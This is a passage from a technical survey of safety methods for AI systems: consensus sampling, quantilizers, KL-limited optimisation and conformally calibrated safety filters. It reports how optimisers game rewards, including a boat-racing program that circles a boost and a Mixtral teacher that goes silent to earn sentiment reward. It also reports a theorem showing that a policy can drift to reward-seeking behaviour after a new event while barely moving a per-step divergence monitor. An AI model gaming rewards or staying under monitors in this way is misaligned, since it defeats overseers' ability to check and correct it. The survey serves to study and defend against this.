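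Kalai and colleagues also prove that no other rule achieves a better trade-off between risk and abstention. In the worst case over which answers are unsafe and which s models are safe, any different rule that abstains no more often has a risk that is a larger multiple of the safe models' risk. In the example, the rule with unlimited rounds would return A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, each twice the mean of that answer's two lowest probabilities. If another rule returned A with probability 0.7, that would be 2.33 times the mean for A. If A were unsafe and Models 2 and 3 were safe, the other rule's risk would be 2.33 times their average risk. Abstaining lowers every answer's probability by the same factor, so the same argument covers any number of rounds. A designer with outside evidence about which models are safe could do better.

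### Why s acts as a cutoff

The system can return an answer only if at least k − s + 1 models give it nonzero probability, one more than the number of models that may be unsafe. A smaller s is therefore stricter. With s = 1 in the example, the system can return only A, and it abstains 73% of the time. With s = 3, it accepts every draft and never abstains, but it returns C 30% of the time.

With s = 1 and a single round, the output probabilities are the same minimums that the Bayesian imitator takes over its top set, and the chance of abstaining equals the imitator's chance of asking. So s plays much the same role as the posterior cutoff α. Lowering s leads to more abstentions, while raising it keeps the output closer to what the models would produce on their own but can allow an unsafe model to influence it. The theorem gives no way to determine how many models are safe. If s is set too high,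 the average on the right-hand side of the bound includes an unsafe model, and the bound may no longer restrict anything.

### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues tested the procedure on random strings of 64 bits, with k = 3 and s = 2. One safe source was uniform, and the other produced a 1 in each position with probability 0.52. The unsafe source was uniform except that it always produced the same pattern in m of the positions, and any string with this pattern counted as unsafe. They varied m from 1 to 16 and R from 1 to 5, and ran 20,000 trials for each setting.

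Consensus sampling suppressed longer patterns more strongly, as the bound predicts, because a uniform source produces a one-bit pattern half the time but a 16-bit pattern only once in 65,536 strings. Increasing the number of rounds, R, reduced abstention. For 16-bit patterns, the formula gives an abstention rate of about 56% with one round and 6% with five.

The other experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open image-generation model, and 30 prompts such as a lighthouse in a storm. Two of the three sources sampled from the model in the ordinary way. The third, unsafe source produced normal-looking images that hid a number. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time.

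Consensus sampling returned no unsafe images. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe images reaches 12%.

The test was also easy, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a sanity check. The unsafe source put all its probability on a single image, which the ordinary sources were almost certain not to produce. The ordinary sources were all the same model, so they overlapped completely. In that case Z is about one half, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which roughly match the experimental results.

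### How much real models overlap

Separately trained language models may overlap very little on long answers, even if all of them are harmless. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) provide evidence for this in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, the paper that inspired consensus sampling. They split the training data in two and train a model on each half, so that for any given copyrighted work, at least one model has never seen it. The combined model samples each output in proportion to the smaller of the probabilities that the two models assign to it. Any output is then at most 1/Z times as likely as under the model that did not see the work, where Z is the overlap between the two models' distributions.

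Vyas and colleagues applied this to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With models of 350 million parameters, the bound averaged 0.228 bits per token, which means a token becomes at most 2^0.228, or 1.17, times as likely. With 125 million parameters, it averaged 0.508 bits. The bounds add across tokens, so 0.228 bits per token becomes 22.8 bits over 100 tokens, a factor of about 7 million.

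That is acceptable for copyright, because a particular passage of 100 tokens typically has a probability of around 2^(−322) under the model that never saw it. It would not protect against a broad class of bad answers with a combined probability of one in a million. Consensus sampling avoids the multiplication by judging whole answers, but if the models' overlap were only one in 7 million, it would need millions of rounds to return an answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that the overlap need not shrink at a constant rate as the text gets longer, since a good model tends to continue whatever style the text already has.

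Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, measured abstention with groups of four language models trained from the same base. All four had learned to label short commands, and one, two or three of them had also trained on bad medical advice. With s = 1 and R = 20, consensus sampling returned 321 to 326 of 360 labels but only one or two of 80 medical answers, none of them bad. Models agree much more easily on a short label in a fixed format than on a paragraph of advice.

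With s = 3 and one badly trained model, it returned every label and 78 of the 80 medical answers, one of which was bad. The theorem does not explain this result, because its bound is much weaker. The other three models gave bad advice in 2, 3 and 5 of 80 answers on their own, an average of 4.17%, and the bound is 20 times that, or about 83%.

Narang and colleagues also tried taking the lowest probability that any model gave each possible next token, then rescaling these minimums to sum to 1. This method always produces an answer, because it can exclude a disputed word without withholding the whole response. It produced bad medical advice in 8 to 13 of 80 answers, depending on how many of the models were badly trained.

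Kalai and colleagues suggest designing models to overlap more. For example, several large models could each write a short hint for one small, trusted model, which would then write the answer. Another option is to multiply the chance of acceptance by 2^L, capped at 1. This makes abstention much rarer but also multiplies the bound on risk by 2^L.

### Answering anyway

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026) remove abstention in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*. Their method, reliable consensus sampling, runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected drafts. If every round fails, it shortlists at most s drafts, choosing those that had the highest chance of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities the models gave it, then returns the draft with the largest total.

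The bound on risk in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* therefore has an extra term:

risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the draft chosen at the end is unsafe. Cui and colleagues treat this term as negligible because Z is positive and (1 − Z)^R shrinks as R grows. But a positive Z can still be very small. If Z is one in a million, (1 − Z)^R is still 0.999 after 1,000 rounds, and nearly all answers come from the final choice.

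In the worked example, the system returns answer C about 8% of the time, although two of the three models would never produce it. C reaches the shortlist of two if at least two of the three rejected drafts are C, which happens in about 65% of failed runs. It then wins because Model 3 gives it a probability of 0.9, while no model gives A more than 0.6 or B more than 0.5.

In their experiments, Cui and colleagues built the safe models' distributions from the outputs of three Qwen language models, then perturbed those distributions to simulate unsafe models. With a safe majority, the share of runs ending in a safe model's answer rose from 20% to 83%, and abstention fell from 72% to zero. If the remaining runs ended in unsafe models' answers, as the definitions imply, the share of those runs rose from about 8% to 17%, or from about 16% to 32% when the unsafe models colluded.

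Among the answers given, the share from unsafe models fell from 28% to 17% with a safe majority and from 92% to 32% under collusion. Which comparison matters depends on whether abstaining is acceptable. The measure also depends only on which model wrote an answer, so a harmless answer from an unsafe model counts against the method.

### Repeated use and shared errors

The guarantee of consensus sampling applies to one prompt at a time. A risk of one in a hundred million per answer can add up to 1% over a million answers. Each element of the set U is a single answer, so the bound does not cover harm that arises only when several answers are combined.

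Agreement also does not help if all the models make the same mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports how often four language models from different families were right when they all gave the same answer. Unanimous answers were correct 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, two harder tests of knowledge and reasoning. This panel compared final answers rather than probabilities, but consensus sampling has the same weakness. If every model gives a wrong answer a probability of 25%, the bound with R = 4 is 100%, and the models' agreement makes the system more likely to accept that answer.

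## What happens when an optimiser is built on top of an imitator

An imitator can at best do about as well as its demonstrator. Developers who want better performance add an optimiser, a procedure that looks for actions that score highly on a measure of success, such as profit or users' ratings. The score usually omits part of what the developer wants, and a strong optimiser tends to find actions that exploit the omission. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling one spot to collect the same boost repeatedly, without finishing the race.

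An imitator can restrain an optimiser built on top of it, because the imitator gives low probability to actions that its human demonstrator rarely takes. How well this works depends on how the developer ties the optimiser to the imitator, and on how much probability the imitator gives to actions the demonstrator would never take.

### Sampling from the top share of an imitator's actions

Jessica Taylor proposed one such tie, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer ranks actions by their expected score and draws one at random from the top share q of the imitator's distribution. (Here q is a share of actions, not a percentile of disagreement scores.) MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the institute where Taylor worked, mentions a trading program that might crash the stock market while trying to make money. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

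| Action | Expected profit | Imitator | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| routine trade | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| good trade | 3 | 0.080 | 0.80 | 0 |
| clever trade | 5 | 0.019 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| trade that crashes the market | 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A pure optimiser would crash the market every time. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 crashes it once in 100 trades, and its expected profit is 4.35, compared with 1.34 for the imitator. With q = 0.01 the expected profit rises to 14.5, but most of that comes from the crash. With q = 0.001 the quantilizer always crashes the market. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns about this pattern, in which tightening the quantile seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system may suddenly fail.

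The safety bound follows from the way the table is built. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top share q and divides the remaining probabilities by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Let D(a) be the imitator's probability for action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's, and c(a) the cost of a, which must not be negative. Then

expected cost of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = (expected cost of the imitator)/q.

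If the imitator causes some harm with probability one in a million and q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes it with probability at most one in ten thousand.

This bound is relative to the imitator. Suppose the demonstrator's chance of causing the harm is one in a million, and the imitator's is 100 times higher, at one in ten thousand. The quantilizer's limit is then one in 100. To lower that limit to one in ten thousand, the developer would have to set q to 1, which is plain imitation. If the demonstrator would never cause the harm but the imitator might, no multiple of the demonstrator's risk bounds the quantilizer's risk. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises this objection to quantilizers that start from a learned generative model, and adds that they offer little extra optimisation for the computation they use.

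That extra computation comes from sampling. A simple substitute for a quantilizer is to draw N actions from the imitator and take the best, which is almost as good according to a comment on *explained simply quantilizers*. An action's chance of appearing among N draws is at most N times its original probability, so N corresponds to 1/q. Training a single network to behave as a quantilizer would avoid the repeated draws, but how to do that is an open problem, according to a reply in Forethought's newsletter.

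### When quantilizing is the best choice

Taylor proved that no strategy gets a higher visible score than a quantilizer with the same worst-case expected hidden harm, if the developer knows only that hidden harm is never negative and that the imitator's expected hidden harm is at most k. Carey restates the proof. If a rival strategy makes one action 100 times as likely as the imitator does, and raises no other action's probability by a larger factor, all the hidden harm might come from that action, so the rival's expected hidden harm could be 100k. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same worst case, and it gets the highest visible score possible without making any action more than 100 times as likely.

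The argument fails if the score can also omit benefits. For example, a quantilizer might skip the demonstrator's routine equipment checks because they earn no points. Carey proves that if the omitted benefits are unlimited but the omitted harms are not, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimisation. If both are unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, although the true aim was to hop far without falling. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate only the highest-scoring human recordings. They beat a pure optimiser on the true aim in all three tasks. Compared with a plain imitator, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at pinball and at driving a car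 out of a valley.

The theorem applied to only one of the three tasks, pinball, so it does not explain where quantilizing helped. A small q also leaves little data to learn from, since 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four.

The bound weakens over long tasks, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. If a program quantilizes each of ten decisions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10^10 times as likely as it would be under the imitator alone. Quantilizing over whole plans would keep the factor at 10, but the program would have to sample and rank them.

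The choice of base distribution matters at least as much as q. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that quantilizers with a uniform base distribution over actions still tend to seek power under most scoring functions. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid handing its decisions to a pure optimiser if doing so is very unlikely under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it builds new agents. Both points follow from the 1/q bound. A quantilizer based on an imitation of a travel agent would rarely write an optimiser because the imitation would almost never write one, whereas an imitation of a machine-learning engineer might do so every day.

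### Limiting the divergence from an imitator

Developers of language models usually restrain optimisation with the KL divergence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then optimise a language model to score highly on it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual objective as maximising

expected reward − β × KL(optimised policy ‖ reference policy).

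The reference policy is often the language model after it has been trained to imitate example answers, and β sets how strongly moving away from it is penalised. The same idea appears in planning. The main planner in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) multiplies each action's probability under a fitted imitation of past behaviour by exp(score/β), then rescales. With β = 1, if one action scores 10 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 22,000.

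A KL limit is weaker than a quantilizer's bound. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 diverges from its imitator by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But a policy limited only to 4.6 nats of divergence can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 38%, because KL divergence is an average and the policy can concentrate all of it on one event. If the limit is 13.8 nats, the policy can make the event certain.

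If an optimised policy has a finite KL divergence from the imitator, it can't take actions to which the imitator assigns zero probability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that a limit on total variation distance doesn't guarantee this. A policy that maximises reward within such a limit raises the probability of only reward-maximising actions, even if the imitator copies the demonstrator perfectly. With a limit of 0.01, it could take an action that the demonstrator never takes up to 1% of the time.

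Even when a KL penalty works, it slows optimisation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) associates smaller penalties with more reward hacking, where the reward model's scores are high without real improvement. In image generation, *GARDO* (2025) found that a standard penalty reduced reward hacking but left the score more than 10 points lower for the same compute. It addressed this by updating the reference policy during training and applying the penalty mainly to images on which an ensemble of reward models was uncertain.

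### Why closeness to the imitator is not closeness to the demonstrator

Training an imitator reduces KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator). This divergence is large if the imitator gives too little probability to something the demonstrator does, but it hardly changes if the imitator gives a little probability to something the demonstrator never does. The optimiser must keep KL(optimised policy ‖ imitator) below a limit. Both divergences can be small while KL(optimised policy ‖ demonstrator), which matters for safety, is infinite.

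Cohen and colleagues use a single yes-or-no choice to prove that a policy can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator never presses a certain button, and the imitator presses it with probability 0.01. The divergence of the demonstrator from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or only about 0.01 nats. An optimised policy that also presses the button with probability 0.01 has zero divergence from the imitator, but infinite divergence from the demonstrator. If the optimised policy is allowed to diverge from the imitator by about 4.6 nats, it can press the button every time.

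The 1% need not be a defect in the imitator. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful Bayesian imitator should give some probability to the many actions its data don't rule out. The optimiser can then choose any of these actions, even if the imitator gave it probability only out of uncertainty.

### A theorem about unprecedented events

Cohen and colleagues' main negative result shows that an optimiser can use this permission while diverging only slightly from the imitator. Their imitator averages over all programs, using the earlier prior that favours short ones. Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the arrival of the billionth step. Once E happens, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward while diverging from the imitator by at most Δ bits over the whole rest of the run. Here Δ is the length of the code needed to recognise E, compute the reward and search for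 a policy that reaches a chosen reward level.

The proof pairs every program on the list with a modified version that behaves like the original until E happens and then follows the reward-seeking policy. The modified program needs at most Δ extra bits, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. The two programs make identical predictions until E happens, so the data up to then don't change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, the modified programs therefore hold at least about 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is then at most Δ bits, which bounds the divergence.

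If Δ were 30 bits, for example, the switch would use at most about 21 nats of the budget, however long the run continued. Over a million further actions, that averages about 0.00002 nats per action, so a developer who monitored only the average would see almost no change. A policy can also save its budget by copying the imitator until a suitable event occurs.

More demonstrations help very little. A simple event is no longer unprecedented once it has happened, but new simple events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

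The modified programs resemble the hostile models in the debate about inner alignment. If they hold only a tiny share of the weight, an imitator that samples its actions will rarely follow one. The theorem is therefore compatible with Cohen and Hutter's claim that advanced imitation alone is probably safe. An optimiser is more likely to follow one of these programs because it searches for the actions they recommend.

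It is uncertain how far this applies to real systems. No computer can run the ideal imitator, and the theorem shows that a bad policy fits within the budget but doesn't show that training will find it. The danger also depends on the assumption that policies with nearly maximal reward are unsafe.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues optimised the base version of the language model Mixtral-8x7B, which only predicts text. The optimised policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's replies. The reward was the positivity of each reply's sentiment, scored from 0 to 1 by another model. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

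The researchers first applied a fixed KL penalty per token, as developers usually do. They could not find a penalty size that worked, because either the penalty failed to constrain the policy once it had found a high-reward strategy, or the policy never learned anything. They then built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation, and trained policies with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

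With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, earning a reward of 0.5 each. The first few empty lines used much of the budget, but later ones used little, because the base model then assigned high probability to the pattern continuing. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats was too small for complete silence, but the teacher used nearly all of it to move towards silence.

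GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the 20-nat teacher better than the base model's teacher in 11.3% of comparisons, the 10-nat teacher better than the base model's in 15.3%, and the 20-nat teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 17.7%. The margins of error were about four percentage points. It rated the 20-nat teacher more complex or unpredictable than the base model's in only 4% of comparisons.

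The researchers also retrained the policies on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total divergence budgets. Empty lines remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, although the budget per token had halved. This fits the theorem, in which a lasting change in behaviour adds to the divergence only once. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

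They also argue that the silent teachers were further from real conversations than from the base model. A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain only if the base model gives it a probability of at least e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly does not reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." Their argument is plausible, but nobody measured the divergence from the real data.

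The experiment supports the idea that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple behaviour with only a small penalty. It did not test another step in the theoretical argument, that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be simple, because the behaviour in the experiment was silence, which is simple for other reasons.

### Replacing the imitator with a minimum over plausible models

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but measuring it against the conservative imitator instead of a weighted average of models. The conservative imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it. That probability never exceeds the demonstrator's as long as the true model is in the set.

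The rest of the proof takes one line. Write π for the optimised policy, ν for the minimum and μ for the demonstrator. Since ν ≤ μ for every action, log(π/ν) ≥ log(π/μ) for every action, and averaging over the actions that π takes gives

KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ).

So any policy within 10 nats of the minimum is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. In the button example, the true model assigns probability zero to pressing the button, so the minimum is zero and no finite budget allows the optimiser to press it. The modified programs in the theorem also lose their influence, because a model in the top set can only lower the minimum.

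The guarantee requires the true model to stay in the top set, which again requires realizability and a small enough α. It is also no stronger than a KL limit to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would cause an accident once in a million runs, a policy within 10 nats could still cause it in about 76% of them. The repair protects best against things the demonstrator would never do. A quantilizer could also use the minimum. If no action gets more than 1/q times its minimum probability across the top set, none gets more than 1/q times the demonstrator's probability.

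The drawback is that the system may refuse to act. When the models disagree, the minimums add up to less than 1, so a policy that always acts has to exceed some of them. In the earlier example with two models and three directions, they added up to 0.8. A policy that must always choose a direction then diverges by at least −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, at each such step, and would use up a budget of 20 nats after about 90 steps. If it may decline to choose 20% of the time, it can match the minimums exactly, with zero divergence. If every minimum is zero, the system has to refuse.

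Cohen and colleagues suggest giving unfinished runs a value of zero, so that the optimiser acts whenever its budget allows. When the budget does not allow it to act, they suggest asking the demonstrator. They expect the method to limit how far a system can surpass people, and describe the likely result as decently superhuman performance without catastrophe.

### Pessimism in practice

No published system seems to have used this minimum as the base for an optimiser. The obvious approximation is an ensemble. Cohen and colleagues' warning about ensembles that miss part of the posterior is especially relevant here, because optimisation favours actions that exploit the gaps. Small errors also add up. If the ensemble's minimum exceeded the demonstrator's probability by 10% at every token, after 256 tokens a policy could be 24 nats further from the demonstrator than from the minimum, which is more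 than the whole budget in the Mixtral experiment.

Narang and colleagues tested a token-by-token minimum that is close to the proposal. But their rescaling can raise a probability above the demonstrator's, and they did not build an optimiser on top of the imitator.

Most recent work applies pessimism to the reward instead. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one formula that covers several ways of combining an ensemble of reward models. It replaces the reward r with

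−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the ensemble. If three models score an answer 1, 1 and −2, the plain average is 0, but with β = 1 the formula gives about −1. A large β brings the result close to the average and a small one close to the lowest score.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar correction when a system draws many answers and picks the best, subtracting a penalty meant to be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* gives a Bayesian agent a prior that allows for a very large negative reward, although true rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long record of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel scheme and believes it could lose a lot. *Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes training an agent against an adversary that may choose any sufficiently plausible model in which the agent's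 actions turn out badly. The adversary's freedom to choose less plausible models plays a role similar to α.

These methods can work without an imitator that underestimates every action, but they then lack the inequality that made the proof short. If all the reward models overrate an unfamiliar answer, the corrected reward is still too high. With several models of the demonstrator, it takes only one that rules the answer out to block it.

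Staying close to a reference policy is not a reliable substitute either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) used three small language models, trained on resampled data, both to supply the reward and to measure uncertainty. Policies that stayed closer to their reference during training on fixed data exploited the reward more when they later learned from their own new answers.

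## What a threshold calibrated on past data does and does not guarantee

Most of the guarantees so far require the true demonstrator, or at least some safe models, to be among the candidates. Conformal prediction, a statistical way of setting cutoffs, gives a much weaker guarantee without that requirement. It works with any disagreement score, however crude, and limits how often the score triggers the fallback in familiar conditions.

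### Why a score's rank limits false alarms

In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the designer keeps n familiar runs out of the training data. (Training pushes the ensemble's members to agree on the runs they learn from, so scores from those runs would be too low.) The designer computes one disagreement score for each held-out run, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate f, and sets the cutoff at the score with rank

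k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − f)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and a rate of 10%, 51 × 0.9 is 45.9, so the cutoff is the 46th score.

The proof assumes only that the held-out runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same 51 runs is equally probable. The new run's score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 51 places when all the scores are ranked together. It exceeds the 46th held-out score only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%. In general the probability is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most f because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − f). Ties can only reduce this probability. Using the plain 90th percentile, the 45th score, would give a probability of 6/51, or 11.8%, slightly above the target.

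Ten runs are too few for any finite cutoff to guarantee a rate of 5%, because the formula would set the cutoff at the 11th of ten scores. If the cutoff is the highest of the ten, a new familiar run still has a 1/11 chance, or 9.1%, of exceeding it. At least 19 runs are needed for a rate of 5%, and at least 99 for 1%.

The 9.8% is an average over the sets of 50 runs that the designer might have collected. If the runs are independent, the true rate for the set actually collected has about a 43% chance of exceeding 10% and about an 11% chance of exceeding 15%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a higher rank so that the bound holds with a chosen confidence for the particular runs collected. With 50 runs, a maximum rate of 10% and 95% confidence, its rule selects the largest score.

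### Alarms per step and alarms per run

A cutoff that few familiar steps exceed can still cause a false alarm in most runs. If 2% of familiar steps exceed it and a robot makes 200 decisions per run, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, assuming the steps are independent. Reducing that chance to 10% would require a rate of about 0.05% per step.

Steps within a real run are correlated, because one awkward view of an object can raise the score for many frames in a row. False alarms therefore cluster in fewer runs than they would if steps were independent, but how many fewer depends on the task. The correlation also makes the calibration less reliable, because 10,000 steps from 50 runs carry much less information than 10,000 independent steps.

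The usual remedy is to give each run a single score, the maximum over its steps. The rank rule then bounds the chance of any false alarm during a run. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this with smoothed scores, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) does it with scores from successful runs. Exchangeability can still fail between runs, for example because hardware wears, sensors drift or operators change their habits.

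### Misses need a separate guarantee

The proof doesn't require the score to measure unfamiliarity. If a designer gave every run a random score, the false-alarm bound would still hold, but the cutoff would catch only about 10% of unfamiliar runs. Calibration also can't fix a score that stays low where it should be high, as the variance often did in Petrazzini and Antonelo's racing game.

To limit misses in the same way, a designer needs examples of what the system should catch. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a fallback to limit the chance that a robot accepts an action that causes a spill. With 50 recorded spills, a cutoff at the fifth-lowest score would let through at most 5/51 of new spills. This limit applies only to spills that resemble the recorded ones, and it does not limit the false-alarm rate.

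### A safety filter that uses an ensemble of dynamics models

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies conformal calibration to an ensemble of dynamics models, which predict the effects of actions. Disagreement in this ensemble is about what will happen next, rather than about what the demonstrator would do, as it is in an ensemble of policies. The method can therefore guard any controller, including a person steering the robot remotely.

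The method starts from a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short code and predicts how each action will change the code. Another network detects codes that represent failures, such as a collapsed tower. By training inside the world model, the system learns which action is safest in each state and how far from failure the robot would stay if it kept taking the safest actions. When the robot runs, a safety filter lets the controller act while this margin is large enough, and otherwise substitutes the safest action.

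World models can predict false outcomes where they lack data. In one example, the training data doesn't include a danger zone, and the model predicts that a car driving into it will jump to a safe place. The filter would therefore rate the move as safe. To prevent this, Seo and colleagues count any predicted transition with high disagreement as a failure, so the filter learns to avoid such transitions in advance, as it does known failures.

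Each member of the ensemble predicts a bell curve over the next code. Disagreement is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If all members predict the same wide curve, disagreement is zero, because the predictions match even though each one represents a random outcome. Disagreement is large when the members predict narrow curves centered on different values.

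Seo and colleagues found that scoring each run by its maximum made the cutoff too lenient, because the scores are noisy. They instead use one quantile within each run and another across runs. In simulation, a run's score is the value that 95% of its transitions do not exceed, and the rank rule then sets a cutoff that at least 95% of new familiar runs should not exceed. In the hardware test both figures are 90%, so with 30 held-out runs the cutoff is the 28th-lowest score.

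This guarantee is weaker than a bound on false alarms per run. In the hardware test, a familiar run has at most a 10% chance that more than a tenth of its transitions exceed the cutoff. Every run of 200 transitions could have 20 above the cutoff without violating the guarantee, so the fallback could trigger in every run.

Seo and colleagues conclude that they can reliably class a transition above the cutoff as unfamiliar, since familiar ones rarely exceed it. This doesn't follow if unfamiliar transitions are rarer than familiar ones that exceed the cutoff. If 1% of transitions are unfamiliar and all of them exceed the cutoff, but 5% of familiar ones do too, only about one in six transitions above the cutoff is unfamiliar.

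In one simulation, a car had to avoid a region that none of its 1,000 training runs had entered. With the calibrated cutoff, the filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the cutoff by 0.3 reduced its accuracy on unsafe states to 43%. In a similar task with a known obstacle, the ensemble helped most when the data included few random runs. With 500 random runs, a filter without the ensemble did as well.

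Another simulated task was to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The controller alone failed in 41% of 1,000 trials. The plain filter reduced this to 30%, and the filter with the ensemble reduced it to 20%. However, the filter with the ensemble intervened 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the plain filter, and left 8% of trials unfinished, compared with 1%. Measuring disagreement by the variance of the ensemble members' mean predictions lowered the failure rate slightly further, to 18%, but left 28% of trials unfinished.

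Seo and colleagues repeated the block task with a controller trained to imitate 200 safe runs. The filter with the ensemble reduced failures from 44% to 15%. Unfinished trials accounted for most of the difference, rising from 4% to 28%, while successes rose only from 52% to 57%.

In a hardware experiment, a robot arm had to extract a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The researchers replayed 50 command sequences that had previously made the tower collapse. The robot failed in 82% of replays with the plain filter and 8% with the ensemble. Because every sequence was a known failure, the test measured misses but not false alarms. In a separate demonstration, a person steering the arm could still tilt and extract blocks with the filter on.

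If even the fallback action leads to disagreement above the cutoff, the robot halts. In the Jenga task, the robot kept working after the target block changed colour, but halted when the scene looked very different from the training data.

Seo and colleagues point out that their statistical guarantee covers the detection of unfamiliar transitions, not the safety of the whole filter. The filter also changes what the robot does, so runs with the filter on may not resemble the runs used for calibration.

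### Decisions that do not affect the next case

Calibration is easier when each decision concerns a new person and doesn't affect who comes next. Jin and Egami (2026) study this setting in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. For each person, the learner chooses between a treatment and the status quo, which is the fallback, and the outcome is either good or bad. The method limits the probability that the learner treats someone who would have a good outcome without treatment but a bad one with it.

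Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without treatment, so the data never show whom the treatment harms. Jin and Egami instead flag everyone the treatment could harm, meaning treated people with bad outcomes and untreated people with good ones. This group includes everyone the treatment would harm, along with many others. A separate model scores how favourable treatment looks for each person. The learner treats a new person only if few flagged people have scores at least as favourable.

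Suppose there are 199 people in the calibration data and the acceptable risk is 2.5%. The learner treats a new person if at most four flagged people score as well or better. Now consider everyone among the 200 people, including the new one, whom treatment would harm. At most five of them can have four or fewer others in that group scoring as well or better. The new person is equally likely to be any of the 200, so the chance of treating and harming that person is at most 5/200, or 2.5%. Flagging extra people only makes treatment rarer.

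The proof holds even if the scoring model is inaccurate. It assumes that the new person comes from the same population as the data, that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, and that the experimenters assigned treatment at random with known probabilities. If they must estimate those probabilities, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and only if either the model of who got treated or the model of outcomes is right. When the new population has a different mix of people, reweighting the data can preserve the bound, as long as people with the same features still respond in the same way.

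The bound applies to the share of all people who are both treated and harmed. If the learner treats only 5% of people, a limit of 2.5% would allow it to harm half of the people it treats.

Jin and Egami applied the method to a trial in which an AI model tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. They counted an outcome as good if a person's belief score ended below 50. The estimated harm rate was 3.9% if all 667 people in the test set were treated, above the chosen limit of 2.5%. The version designed to maximise good outcomes treated 605 people, with an estimated harm rate of 2.5%. With this version, an estimated 25% of people had good outcomes, compared with 27% if everyone were treated and 10% if nobody were.

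### When the learner's own actions change the data

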